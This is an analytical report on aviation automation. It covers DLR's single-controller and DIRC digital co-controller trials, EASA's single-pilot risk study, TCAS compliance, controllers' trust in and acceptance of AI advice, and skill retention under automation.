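The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has been looking for this balance in its research on single-controller operation, in which one person does the jobs of both the executive and the planner. Europe is short of controllers, and some already work this way in light traffic, for example at night. DLR wanted to know whether better tools would make it workable in heavier traffic. *The Automation Evolves in CWP* (2022) set out a three-stage plan in which a digital co-controller takes over time-consuming tasks.

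DLR first tested support tools without the digital controller, in autumn 2023. Hunger, Böhm and colleagues (2025) report in *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency* that seven controllers from Germany and Austria managed simulated traffic over north-west Germany, in pairs and alone. Traffic was at 40% or 80% of the sector's declared capacity, the maximum number of aircraft allowed in during a given period. The controllers did not know the sector, so the researchers assumed that 80% would feel like 100% in a familiar one. When working alone, the controllers had six extra tools, including one that highlighted conflicts and one that automatically accepted requests from neighbouring sectors if they caused no conflict.

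Aircraft lost separation seven times in the 11 runs with pairs of controllers and never in the 14 runs with a lone controller. This does not strongly support the title's claim of increased safety, because the difference was not statistically significant and the trial varied equipment as well as staffing. Only the lone controllers had the extra tools, and a pair with conflict highlighting might have done just as well.

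The lone controllers also had a large advantage in communication. The researchers assumed that every aircraft could receive basic instructions by data link and that pilots would reply about as fast as they do by voice, although they put the usual data link response time today at two minutes. In heavy traffic, the executive in a pair spent 22% of the run transmitting by radio, compared with 2% for the lone controller. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore depend on equipment that many aircraft do not have, or on pilots replying faster than they do now.

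Workload ratings averaged 2.4 out of 5 on ISA and did not differ significantly between pairs and lone controllers. Lone controllers answered the prompts faster, in 6.6 seconds versus 8.3. Hunger and colleagues suggest that the paired controllers were slower because they were busy talking to each other. This seems more likely than the lone controllers having more spare capacity, because doubling the traffic raised the ratings but left response times unchanged at about 7.3 seconds. The analysis also left out unanswered prompts.

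In light traffic, lone controllers let slightly more aircraft leave the sector at the wrong level than pairs did (an average of 5.8 per run compared with 4.3), but the difference was not significant. Underload is a possible cause, since the lone controllers rated their workload as relaxed. A simpler explanation is that the highlighting tool did not cover exit levels, which a planner would normally have checked.

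In a second trial, twelve controllers worked at two traffic levels above 80% of capacity. Hunger and Materne (2025), in *The Impact of Single Controller Operation vs. Dual-Operator Setups on Workload*, again found no significant difference in NASA-TLX or ISA ratings, but this time the lone controllers answered the prompts more slowly. Hunger and Materne conclude that working alone has substantial potential and does not critically affect workload. There is reason for more caution, because a trial with twelve people can easily miss a real difference in ratings, and the slower answers suggest that lone controllers had less spare capacity in the heavier traffic.

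They also calculate that 10% more traffic raised workload by 14% for controllers working in pairs but by 10% for those working alone. Such percentages are hard to interpret because the points on a rating scale are not units of work. They would also be a poor basis for predicting what happens well above 100% of capacity.

### DIRC and the claim of 25% more traffic

Böhm, Meier and colleagues write in *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working* that the large number of new support tools added workload, and that DLR therefore introduced a digital controller, DIRC (Digital Interactive Reliable Controller). DLR developed it within LOKI, a project on cooperation between people and AI that ran from April 2022 to March 2026, according to Bruder (2024) in *LOKI*. The German and Austrian air traffic providers, EASA and the international federation of controllers' associations took part.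 LOKI also produced an assistant that helps pilots choose alternative routes and airports.

DIRC goes further than decision support, because it issues instructions to some aircraft itself. The human controls the rest and also oversees DIRC's flights. In one version of the design, DIRC controls every aircraft above flight level 365 (nominally 36,500 feet) and passes any problem it cannot solve to the human. *Human Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2026) describes a rival assistant, CODA, which four controllers tried out in Madrid in March 2025. Its developers considered other ways to share the work, such as giving the AI particular tasks, like accepting incoming flights, or particular aircraft, like one that crosses the sector without affecting any others.

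The figure that has drawn attention to DIRC comes from two DLR announcements. *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) reports that human and digital controllers together managed up to 25% more traffic than the maximum specified for a sector. *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* gives the figure as 125% of declared capacity and adds that the controllers handled the traffic safely and efficiently. Neither announcement gives the number of controllers, their workload ratings, the number of separation losses or the share of flights that DIRC handled. Military Aerospace's *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations* says DIRC reduced routine workload, but the DLR announcements contain no measurement to support this.

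If the claim refers to one human working with DIRC, it is a large improvement on the earlier trials. In a sector with a declared capacity of 60 aircraft an hour, a pair of controllers would handle 60, a lone controller with the 2023 tools 48, and a human with DIRC 75. But declared capacity is a planning limit, and a pair of humans might exceed it for an hour in a simulator. To credit DIRC with the extra 25%, DLR would need to show how pairs with the same tools perform at 125% of declared capacity. "Up to" also suggests that 125% was the best result, so it would help to know how often controllers reached it.

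Böhm and colleagues tested DIRC's interface with four controllers and six air traffic experts. Participants looked at a still image of traffic, dealt with a request from the digital controller on a separate part of the workstation, and then tried to find what had changed in the image. They missed about a third of the changes and took an average of 14 seconds to find the others. These were early prototypes, and a still image is a poor imitation of live radar, but the task resembles what DIRC would require many times an hour. The result suggests that attending to the digital controller can make the human less aware of the traffic.

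In normal traffic, participants liked a fixed boundary between the human's airspace and DIRC's, but they found it unhelpful in emergencies. They did not expect DIRC to solve complex situations and preferred to handle the aircraft involved themselves. *User Centered Interface Design for Human Autonomy Teaming in Air Traffic Control* (Tyburzy, Renkhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that German and Austrian controllers later responded well to a working version of the interface. Their response suggests that the interface is usable but provides little evidence about workload at 125%.

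### What if the digital controller fails?

If 75 aircraft enter the same sector each hour and each stays for 12 minutes, as in the earlier rerouting example, the sector holds 15 at a time. If DIRC controls seven of them and stops working, the human controller's share rises from 8 to 15. A lone controller would have 9.6 aircraft at 80% of declared capacity, the heaviest load in the 2023 trial.

The controller can ask neighbouring sectors to hold back traffic, but the aircraft already in the sector take time to leave. Even if no more aircraft entered, the number in the sector would take more than four minutes to fall from 15 to 9.6, or nearly nine minutes if the neighbours could only halve the flow. Meanwhile, the controller would have to take over seven aircraft that DIRC had been guiding, while avoiding conflicts among all 15.

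These numbers depend on an invented split of the traffic, and a real failure could be milder because DIRC might hand back its flights one by one as it approached its limits. *Vergleich verschiedener Degradierungsverfahren von hohen Automationsstufen in der Flugsicherung* (Diedrich, 2026), a student thesis at DLR, compares procedures for reducing automation gradually. A gradual handover helps when the system detects that it is having problems, but not when it crashes without warning.

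Böhm and colleagues call for a safe automatic backup system. It would have to be independent enough of DIRC that one fault could not disable both, and an authority would have to examine it as closely as DIRC. A provider could instead keep a second controller on call, which would use up some of the staff it hoped to save, or limit traffic to what the human can manage alone, which would give up the extra capacity. Hunger and colleagues cite the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, which was caused partly by the high workload of a controller working alone. The 25% result is for a working DIRC, and the traffic a provider could safely accept depends on which of these fallbacks it has.

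### One pilot at the controls in cruise

Cockpit designers have a similar idea for long flights, called extended minimum crew operations (eMCO). Two pilots would fly the take-off, climb, approach and landing, but one would be alone at the controls for part of the cruise while the other rested. Supporters argue that eMCO would save airlines money and give pilots longer sleep on board. Single-pilot operations would go further, with only one pilot for the entire flight.

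EASA commissioned a study of both from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) that included DLR. EASA's *Extended Minimum Crew Operations and Single Pilot Operations Safety Risk Assessment Framework* gives a budget of €930,000 and a contract from August 2022 to August 2024. The researchers used flight simulators to examine how having one pilot at the controls affected workload, situation awareness and decisions on normal flights and when equipment failed (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025, *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*). Other parts of the project dealt with sleep, boredom and incapacitation, and fed into a final risk assessment.

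Average workload is the wrong measure because it hides swings like those that can occur in cruise. For hours the lone pilot may have little to do except watch, and *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia" and Task 6* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats boredom together with fatigue. If a system then fails, the same person has to fly, diagnose the problem, run the checklist and talk to controllers, with nobody to catch mistakes. The resting pilot can help only after waking up, reaching the cockpit and recovering from sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. Workload can therefore go from too low to too high within a minute and stay too high until help arrives.

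Incapacitation is an even harder problem. When one pilot is alone at the controls, no colleague is there to notice that they have stopped responding, so the aircraft has to detect it. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Rutten, Roelen and colleagues, 2024) examines possible ways to detect incapacitation and keep the flight safe afterwards. Because incapacitation is rare, a detector would have the same false-alarm problem as the go-around predictor, and each false alarm might wake the resting pilot.

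The final assessment, *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), appeared in June 2025. African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* quotes its central finding, that a level of safety equivalent to that of normal crews "can currently not be demonstrated". According to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*, the study found that today's cockpits could not adequately reduce the risks from incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking between pilots. It left open whether a future "smart cockpit" that monitored the pilot's health and managed workload could change that conclusion.

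The finding is that reduced crews have not been shown to be as safe in current cockpits, which is a narrower claim than some headlines made. It does not prove that reduced crews are dangerous, but it is enough to refuse approval because the burden of proof lies with those who want to remove a pilot.

Pilots' unions had opposed the idea before the results came out. The European Cockpit Association's position paper *The Human and the concepts of Extended Minimum Crew Operations (eMCO)* argued that automation was not mature enough for a lone pilot. After the study's release, FLYER reported the association's view that the plan had stalled for the time being, and a pilots' statement in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* claimed vindication but conceded that this was "not a final verdict". Unions have jobs at stake, just as manufacturers have aircraft to sell,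 but the study gives the unions' safety argument independent support.

AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) described EASA's decision as a temporary pause, named workload, health monitoring and emergency response as the main concerns, and expected Airbus to continue its research. Dubois, in *Daily Memo*, thought the agency had changed its mind, having explored single-pilot concepts with industry on condition that passenger flights stayed at least as safe. The pause leaves the two-pilot requirement in place, and any manufacturer that tries again will also have to satisfy the minimum-crew rule, 25.1523.

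Research has continued. In November 2025, DLR was evaluating data on pilots' acceptance and human performance from a study of a digital assistant for flights with one pilot at the controls, part of a SESAR project called JARVIS (DLR, 2025). To answer the objections to eMCO, researchers would also have to show what happens when the assistant fails while the other pilot is asleep.

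## When do pilots and controllers follow a recommendation, and when should they?

A pilot alone in cruise, or a controller working without a planning controller, has no colleague who can question a bad recommendation. The tool's effect on safety then depends on whether that one person follows the good recommendations and rejects the bad ones.

### Trust and reliance

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), Lee and See argued for calibrated trust because both too much trust and too little do harm. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation "characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) uses the same definition. Hobbs and Li write that people who overtrust a system rely on it where it performs badly, while people who undertrust it leave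 it unused where it would outperform them. They add that people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, and that any mistake quickly erodes their trust.

Trust can match a tool's average reliability and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a rerouting tool is right 95% of the time in settled weather and 65% of the time in storms, and a traffic manager receives equal numbers of recommendations in each. A manager who accepted 80% of them in both conditions would match the tool's average reliability but trust it too little in settled weather and too much in storms.

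Adjusting the acceptance rate to the weather is not enough either. If the manager accepted a random 65% of the storm recommendations, the decisions would be right only 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.35 = 54.5% of the time, compared with 65% if the manager accepted them all. Selective acceptance therefore helps only people who have some evidence about which recommendations are wrong. Without such evidence, they do best to follow every recommendation or, if the errors are too dangerous, to stop using the tool in storms.

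Trust is also hard to measure because nobody can observe it directly, as Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023) point out in *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*. Researchers can measure stated trust by asking people to rate how dependable a tool seems, or observe reliance by recording how often people accept its advice, how quickly they respond, how much they change the advice before accepting it, and whether they check other evidence.

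Controllers' opinions of advice can differ from what their acceptance of it suggests. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn told five experienced Swedish controllers that some advice came from another controller and the rest from automation, although the solutions were the same. The controllers rated the human's solutions as slightly safer and closer to their own, but they accepted 19 of the 20 recommendations, so the preference made no visible difference to what they did. Two also reported accepting advice they disagreed with, which the acceptance rate alone would not have shown.

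### Why pilots must follow TCAS

In collision avoidance, the user has almost no basis for choosing. Most airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which estimates the time left before a collision by dividing the distance to another aircraft by the rate at which that distance is shrinking. Two airliners approaching head-on at 480 knots each close at 16 nautical miles a minute, so when they are 9.3 nautical miles apart they have about 35 seconds. At cruising altitude, that is roughly when TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". The computers on the two aircraft also communicate with each other, as the aviation news site 50 Sky Shades explains.

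That communication lets TCAS give the two crews compatible instructions. If one crew climbs at 1,500 feet per minute and the other descends at the same rate, the vertical gap between them grows by 50 feet every second. It grows by only 25 feet every second if one crew does nothing, and not at all if one crew does the opposite of its instruction. The design assumes pilots will begin to respond within about five seconds.

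On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Zurich controller responsible for them was working alone and noticed the conflict late. He instructed the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed theirs. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that their advisory was to climb, but the crew kept descending. The controller, who did not know about the advisories, repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

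The Tupolev crew understandably believed the controller, since controllers normally have a fuller picture of the traffic than pilots do. The aircraft's flight manual also treated controllers' instructions as a main protection against collision and TCAS as an additional aid. The German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. In January 2001, a similar conflict between a controller's instruction and a TCAS advisory had nearly caused two Japan Airlines aircraft to collide. In both cases, the controller could not know the most important fact, which was the TCAS advisory the other crew had received.

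In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, made it explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts a controller. The flight operations group OPSGROUP explains that the exception is a greater danger, such as terrain or a stall. Once the crew has reported the advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. A later version of TCAS is better at reversing its instructions when one of the aircraft does not follow them.

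### How often pilots comply

Compliance with this rule looks poor. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, assessed radar data covering nine million flight hours over Europe and classified only 38% of advisories as followed. In 58% of cases, the crew did not follow the advisory or flew the opposite way. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, gives the share of opposite manoeuvres as 34%. FlightGlobal reports that compliance with climb and descend instructions never exceeded 30%, and that about half the pilots did not reach the required vertical speed.

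Some of this noncompliance is due to late responses. When compliance is assessed at eight seconds, a pilot who takes the expected five seconds to react has only three left to change the aircraft's path. Compliance was much better at 12 seconds, but crews still flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly.

The result also depends on what counts as compliance. The full report, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, uses two assessment methods and corrects some figures from its first edition. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found that pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of an advisory's duration but complied fully in only 68% of runs.

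Radar data also cannot show why a crew did not comply. The pilots may have seen the other aircraft and judged it no threat, misread the instruction, or reacted slowly, and each cause would need a different remedy. According to *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, the reasons need separate research. EUROCONTROL conceded that its study was "not well placed" to determine whether the incorrect responses had reduced safety, FlightGlobal reports. But manoeuvres opposite to the instruction are worrying whatever their cause, because they cancel the separation that the other crew is trying to create.

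Aircraft designers have responded by automating more of the manoeuvre. Airbus has a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and the flight director (the display that guides a pilot flying by hand). Automation makes sense here because a crew with half a minute left can rarely improve on the instruction, but it still needs testing for each type of manoeuvre. In Pritchett and Fleming's study, an automatic response increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced the percentage of compliance for climbs that crossed the other aircraft's altitude.

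### Do controllers prefer advice that resembles their own?

By contrast, a controller resolving a conflict several minutes ahead may have several safe solutions, time to compare them, and facts that the tool does not have. Controllers also have their own habits, which could lead them to reject a good solution. Westin, Borst and Hilburn used the term strategic conformance for how closely a tool's apparent way of solving problems matches the user's.

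*Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reports an experiment on this with 16 controllers from Shannon in Ireland, including three trainees. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) gives a fuller account. The controllers first resolved conflicts without advice in two-minute scenarios, while the researchers recorded what they did. In the fourth week, the controllers worked the same scenarios again with what they believed was an automated adviser. The researchers had rotated the traffic and renamed the waypoints to disguise the repetition. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggested solution.

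Half of the advice came from the controller's own earlier solutions, half came from a colleague who had solved the conflict differently but safely, and none came from an algorithm. Controllers accepted 75.0% of the advice based on their own solutions and 56.6% of the advice based on a colleague's. They also responded faster to advice based on their own solutions, taking 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9.

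The controllers therefore rejected 64 of the 256 solutions that were supposedly their own. They may have changed their minds. The experiment does not show prejudice against machines, because it had no condition in which controllers believed the advice came from a person. The same researchers reported in a later paper that some of the "own" solutions were averages of a controller's earlier ones rather than exact copies. The researchers had also told the controllers that the advice would always work but might not be the best solution, and had encouraged them to look for one they preferred.

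The follow-up work was inconclusive. The five experienced controllers accepted almost every recommendation, whichever source the researchers named, so the experiment could not detect a difference between sources. A separate group of nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 recommendations that matched their own solutions (77.8%) and 12 of 18 that did not (66.7%), a difference that was not statistically significant.

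The researchers also had all 14 participants solve one conflict four times. The participants were fairly consistent in broad strategy, such as whether to turn an aircraft behind the other or in front of it, but less so in details such as which way to turn. The researchers looked for consistency in four ways, which made it easier to find some. Even so, the variation makes it plausible that a controller would reject a solution he or she had chosen three weeks earlier.

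In the Shannon experiment, controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quieter ones. Westin suggests that time pressure kept them from evaluating it fully. The higher acceptance did no harm, because all the advice was workable. If some of it had been dangerous, the same tendency would have made controllers less likely to catch it when traffic was heaviest.

Similarity to the user's own solutions is also a poor reason to trust a tool. Westin warns that personalised systems can influence trust regardless of how well they perform. The earlier follow-up paper nevertheless suggests starting with advice that closely matches the controller's habits, then gradually moving to better solutions as trust develops. This might get a good tool into use, but the controller's trust would come from familiarity rather than evidence about the later advice. A tool that copies its user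 would also tend to copy the user's mistakes, which the user would be badly placed to catch.

### The MAHALO trials

MAHALO, a later SESAR project, tried to personalise advice with machine learning. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports trials with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom provided usable data. Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Several weeks later, they received three kinds of advice: one matched the individual's preferences, another matched the group's, and the third came from a model that used neither and was designed to keep aircraft apart with the smallest detours.

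The researchers trained the group model on controllers' data, but they had too little data to train a stable model for each person. They instead worked out the individual preferences themselves from patterns in the recorded solutions, so the personal advice was not really a test of machine learning.

The controllers could accept the advised heading or change it first, and those in Sweden could also reject it and work with the other aircraft. Westin and colleagues report differences between conditions rather than the percentage of advice accepted, and these differences were not consistent. In one scenario, the Italian controllers preferred the optimised advice to the personal advice. Their changes altered the planned distance between the aircraft by an average of 0.54 nautical miles for optimised advice and 1.62 for personal advice. In the same scenario, the Swedish controllers changed the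 personal advice least, by 0.70 miles, compared with 2.02 for the optimised advice. In the other Swedish scenario, controllers agreed more with both the personal and the group advice than with the optimised advice.

A likely reason is that "optimised" meant different things at the two sites. The model's target distance between aircraft was about 7 miles in Italy but more than 10 in Sweden, where the advice also came later. Controllers whose preferred distance was closer to the target generally responded better to the advice. This suggests the distance matters to them, and a tool could let them adjust it.

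The project's guidelines, in Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, go further and say that controllers are more likely to accept a personalised system. The Shannon experiment supports this, but the first Italian scenario does not. Both projects measured whether controllers liked workable advice, but not whether a personalised tool would make them worse at rejecting a dangerous solution, which is the main risk of making advice more agreeable.

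### How controllers learn a tool's weak cases

Experiments lasting a few hours do not capture what people learn from years of using a tool. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed controllers in two British operations rooms, watched trainees in simulators, and held discussions with 12 controllers and with instructors. The research was part of Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute that is developing AI agents for air traffic control.

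The controllers trusted their tools more in some situations than in others. One said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool displayed for a climbing aircraft "were never conflicts", and that controllers had to get good at weeding these out. Another said a tool was right about 90% of the time, but said of some cases, "I've been caught out here before". Procter and Rouncefield call these regions of higher and lower trust "trust contours". Controllers learn them from experience and from tips they exchange with colleagues on their watch, the group that works the same shifts. Different watches use the same tool in somewhat different ways.

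*Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) describes how controllers deal with doubtful output by comparing it with their other tools, drawing on what they know about how the tool works, and recognising unusual cases that need checking. Controllers are also trained never to rely solely on a tool when making a decision.

Controllers adjust to one another in a similar way. When coordinating a flight with an experienced colleague whose style they know, they may leave more unsaid and use shortcuts that save time and fuel. With a newly qualified colleague, they work more formally and state their intentions explicitly. They still have some confidence in the newcomer because they trust the training and checks that qualified that person.

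This is the best description these studies give of calibrated trust in practice. It suggests that a tool can be useful even if it makes some errors, provided its users know where it tends to fail. But the researchers did not compare controllers' beliefs about where a tool fails with a record of its errors, so the study does not show whether those beliefs are accurate. People can misjudge their own checking, as the pilots did in the engine-fire experiment. The tips that controllers on a watch share may also be wrong, or out of date after a software change.

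AI agents would make this kind of learning harder. Controllers can infer something from a colleague's qualification about how he or she will handle unfamiliar traffic, but an agent may fail on a case that looks just like ones it has handled well. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that controllers will need training in an agent's strengths and weaknesses, and that its behaviour must be clear enough for them to learn when to be careful.

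### Do explanations help people reject bad advice?

Explanations could supply the missing evidence about which recommendations are wrong, and EASA's objectives for AI include explainability. But explanations can also make bad advice more convincing. Westin, Borst and Hilburn cite earlier research in which well-designed explanations increased trust but could conceal errors. Theis and colleagues reviewed 48 articles on explainability and acceptance and described the evidence on how explanations affect trust as "inconclusive".

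In the study with nine trainees, one display showed which headings were safe at the aircraft's current speed, and the other showed which combinations of heading and speed were safe. The trainees said the fuller display made it easier to understand the reasoning behind a solution, but they accepted the same share of advice with both displays. The researchers acknowledge that the fuller display showed more about the traffic without necessarily explaining why the tool had recommended one solution over another.

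MAHALO tested the effect of explanation more directly by giving controllers three levels of it. The lowest showed only a line for the advised heading. The middle level added a diagram of headings that would lead to a conflict, and the highest added a sentence of text that included the tool's target distance. More explanation had no significant effect on acceptance overall, and any trend was toward lower acceptance.

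With more explanation, controllers whose preferred distance was close to the tool's tended to respond as well or better, while the others tended to respond worse. In one Italian scenario with the full explanation, controllers in the first group typically left the planned distance unchanged, while those in the second changed it by about 2.6 miles. The explanation apparently helped controllers see whether the advice suited them, which is more useful than a general rise in acceptance. But none of the advice was unsafe, so this is not evidence that explanations help people catch errors.

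Cocchioni and colleagues recognise that transparency can reduce acceptance while helping controllers judge whether advice is appropriate. In the same paper, however, they conclude that a system needs no transparency while its advice is right. But a controller doesn't know in advance whether the advice is right, and an explanation is most valuable when the advice is wrong.

A trial can separate the two effects by including good and bad recommendations and counting the responses to each. In the invented results below, 950 of every 1,000 recommendations are good and 50 are bad.

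| Display | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | All advice accepted | Good recommendations rejected | Bad recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 60% | 78% | 190 | 20 |
| Explanation A | 92% | 44% | 90% | 76 | 28 |
| Explanation B | 88% | 86% | 84% | 114 | 7 |

Explanation A produces the highest overall acceptance but makes users worse at catching errors. Explanation B helps users both accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. Compared with A, it leads to 38 more rejections of good recommendations and 21 fewer acceptances of bad ones, so it is the better choice if accepting a bad recommendation does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a good one (38 / 21). That is almost certainly true when a bad recommendation could put two aircraft on a collision course.

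### What an assessor could require

An assessor could ask the applicant for both percentages instead of a single acceptance rate. Measuring them would require independent controllers to decide before the trial which recommendations were bad, and would require running the same scenarios with and without the tool's explanation. Some of the bad advice should be plausible, such as a turn that resolves the displayed conflict but creates another a few minutes later. If every error is obvious, a high rejection rate is weak evidence of how users would handle subtler ones.

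The trial should also report results for busy and quiet periods separately, because acceptance was higher under pressure at Shannon. It should record any changes controllers make to the advice, since a controller who adds ten degrees to a turn before accepting it relies on the tool differently from one who accepts it unchanged.

Assessors should not aim for users to accept all good advice. The Shannon controllers rejected a quarter of the solutions that were based on their own earlier decisions, and nothing suggests that this was unsafe. Pressing users to accept more could teach them to stop looking for alternatives. TCAS needs a different standard because crews must follow its advice unless there is a greater danger. For TCAS, assessors should measure whether crews move in the right direction and reach the required vertical speed in time.

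For other tools, rejecting a bad recommendation is only the first step. A controller who spots a bad turn with a minute left still has to find a safe one, so the trial should continue until he or she resolves the conflict.

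## Which skills must users keep, and what can training make up for?

When a controller rejects a bad turn suggested by the tool and has a minute to find a good one, the controller is doing work the tool normally does. If the tool is nearly always right, its users get little practice at this work and may have lost the skill by the time they need it.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in the process industries, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argued that designers automate tasks because they think people do them unreliably, but leave people the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The operator then takes over mainly when something has gone wrong, and needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual. By that time the operator may have spent months watching a machine. Bainbridge expected such operators to lose the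 fine timing of their control movements. She also expected them to have trouble recalling how the process works, because people remember best what they use often.

Another kind of knowledge goes out of date within minutes. Operators controlling a process remember what it is doing now, what it will probably do next and what they have already decided. In manually controlled plants, operators would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to gain this knowledge. Someone who has to take over from a machine immediately must act without this knowledge.

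Her argument also applies to tools that only advise. She wrote that people following advice react more slowly than people who have worked out the actions themselves, and that they get no practice in reasoning. A controller who accepts suggested levels all day still gives every instruction over the radio, but rarely has to work out a safe level.

Bainbridge noted a concern that the people then supervising automation had learned their skills by doing the work manually, and that their successors would not have that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, might require the most spending on training.

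This short argument relies on other people's studies, mostly of industrial plants. It is more worrying for aviation because nobody can stop the aircraft in a sector to gain time to think, whereas plant operators can sometimes shut the plant down.

### What airline pilots had kept

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator. The pilots flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches with different amounts of automation, at an airport that most of them did not know. Each flew with a second pilot who worked for the researchers and carried out routine requests, but did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

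The pilots could still fly by hand. With the autopilot and flight director off, they missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds and 5 of 48 assigned altitudes during the arrival, compared with 4 and 1 with the automation on. These differences were not statistically significant. They were less precise in the busier missed approach, where they missed 14 of 64 assigned speeds by hand. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with all of these aids off.

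The pilots did worse at the thinking that goes with flying. In one part of the session, they navigated by radio beacons instead of the flight management computer. In another, the researchers made instruments fail and secretly disabled the warnings for those failures.

| Task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Fly to a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
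| Identify the point for breaking off the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude on the approach | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after breaking off | 6 of 16 |
| Hold altitude with a lagging altimeter | 12 of 16 |
| Hold heading with a faulty heading indicator | 6 of 16 |
| Avoid a stall warning with false airspeed readings | 15 of 16 |

Almost all the pilots could tune and follow the beacon, so they still knew how to use the equipment. They made mistakes when they had to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Similarly, every pilot noticed that something was wrong with the altimeter, but the five who did not compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit all strayed from their altitude.

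These results support Bainbridge's argument about knowledge and reasoning more than her argument about physical control. That makes them more relevant to decision support, which takes over some of the user's thinking but usually doesn't operate the controls. They also agree with a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, in which pilots who had not flown for four months kept most of their hand-eye skill but lost much of their memory for procedures.

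The study did not test the same pilots earlier or compare them with pilots who had kept practising, so it shows how well they performed but not how much skill they had lost. A real colleague might also have caught some of the errors. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often also made more navigation errors, which Casner and colleagues take as a sign that people keep these skills by actively following what the automation does. But less attentive pilots may simply have done worse on the day.

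All 16 pilots had learned to fly on basic instruments early in their careers. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if airlines cut back that early training. Bainbridge made the same point about the next generation, and a study of experienced pilots cannot settle it.

### Weaker evidence about controllers

Procter and Rouncefield (2026) write in *Trust & Air Traffic Control* that researchers in several studies have warned of skill loss if controllers only supervise an AI agent. They cite two works, *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* and the guidance by Smith and colleagues. Both offer design advice rather than experimental measurements of controllers' skills before and after automation.

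SKYbrary's *Minimum Hours in Position* (2025) describes a case that may illustrate such a loss of skill. A controller with a project job worked in the operations room only a few days a month. He saw a conflict between aircraft well in advance and turned them, as he had done many times before, but not far enough, and they lost separation. The same thing happened two months later. He could still recognise a conflict but misjudged how large a turn was needed. One anonymised case cannot show that lack of practice was the cause, and SKYbrary also suggests that controllers like him may still be thinking about their other job.

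### How aircraft approvals rely on training

An approval normally assumes that users have had certain training. In the United States, the FAA convenes a Flight Standardization Board to define that training for a new or significantly changed aircraft type. Its members evaluate the aircraft and publish the minimum training, checking and recent experience that pilots need. They grade the differences between versions of the aircraft by the training those differences require, from self-study to sessions in a full flight simulator. FAA inspectors use the board's report when they approve each airline's training programme.

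In Europe, the aircraft manufacturer proposes operational suitability data, which include a minimum training syllabus for pilots qualifying on that aircraft type. EASA approves these data alongside the design, and airlines and training schools must follow the mandatory parts.

Both processes connect training to the design, but the people who set the training need to understand how the equipment can fail. The board for the 737 MAX did not fully understand MCAS. With a tool based on machine learning, the manufacturer may not know all the ways it can fail either, so the first syllabus will probably need revision after airlines have used the tool for a while.

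The rules on recent experience are a poor check on the skills that Casner and colleagues found weakest. In both systems, an airline pilot generally needs three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. A pilot can meet that requirement without navigating unaided or diagnosing a false instrument reading. Simulator checks cover some of this, but the seven of 16 pilots who said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument indications in recurrent training handled the failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that this practice may cover only a few familiar faults.

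### Controllers' licences and minimum hours

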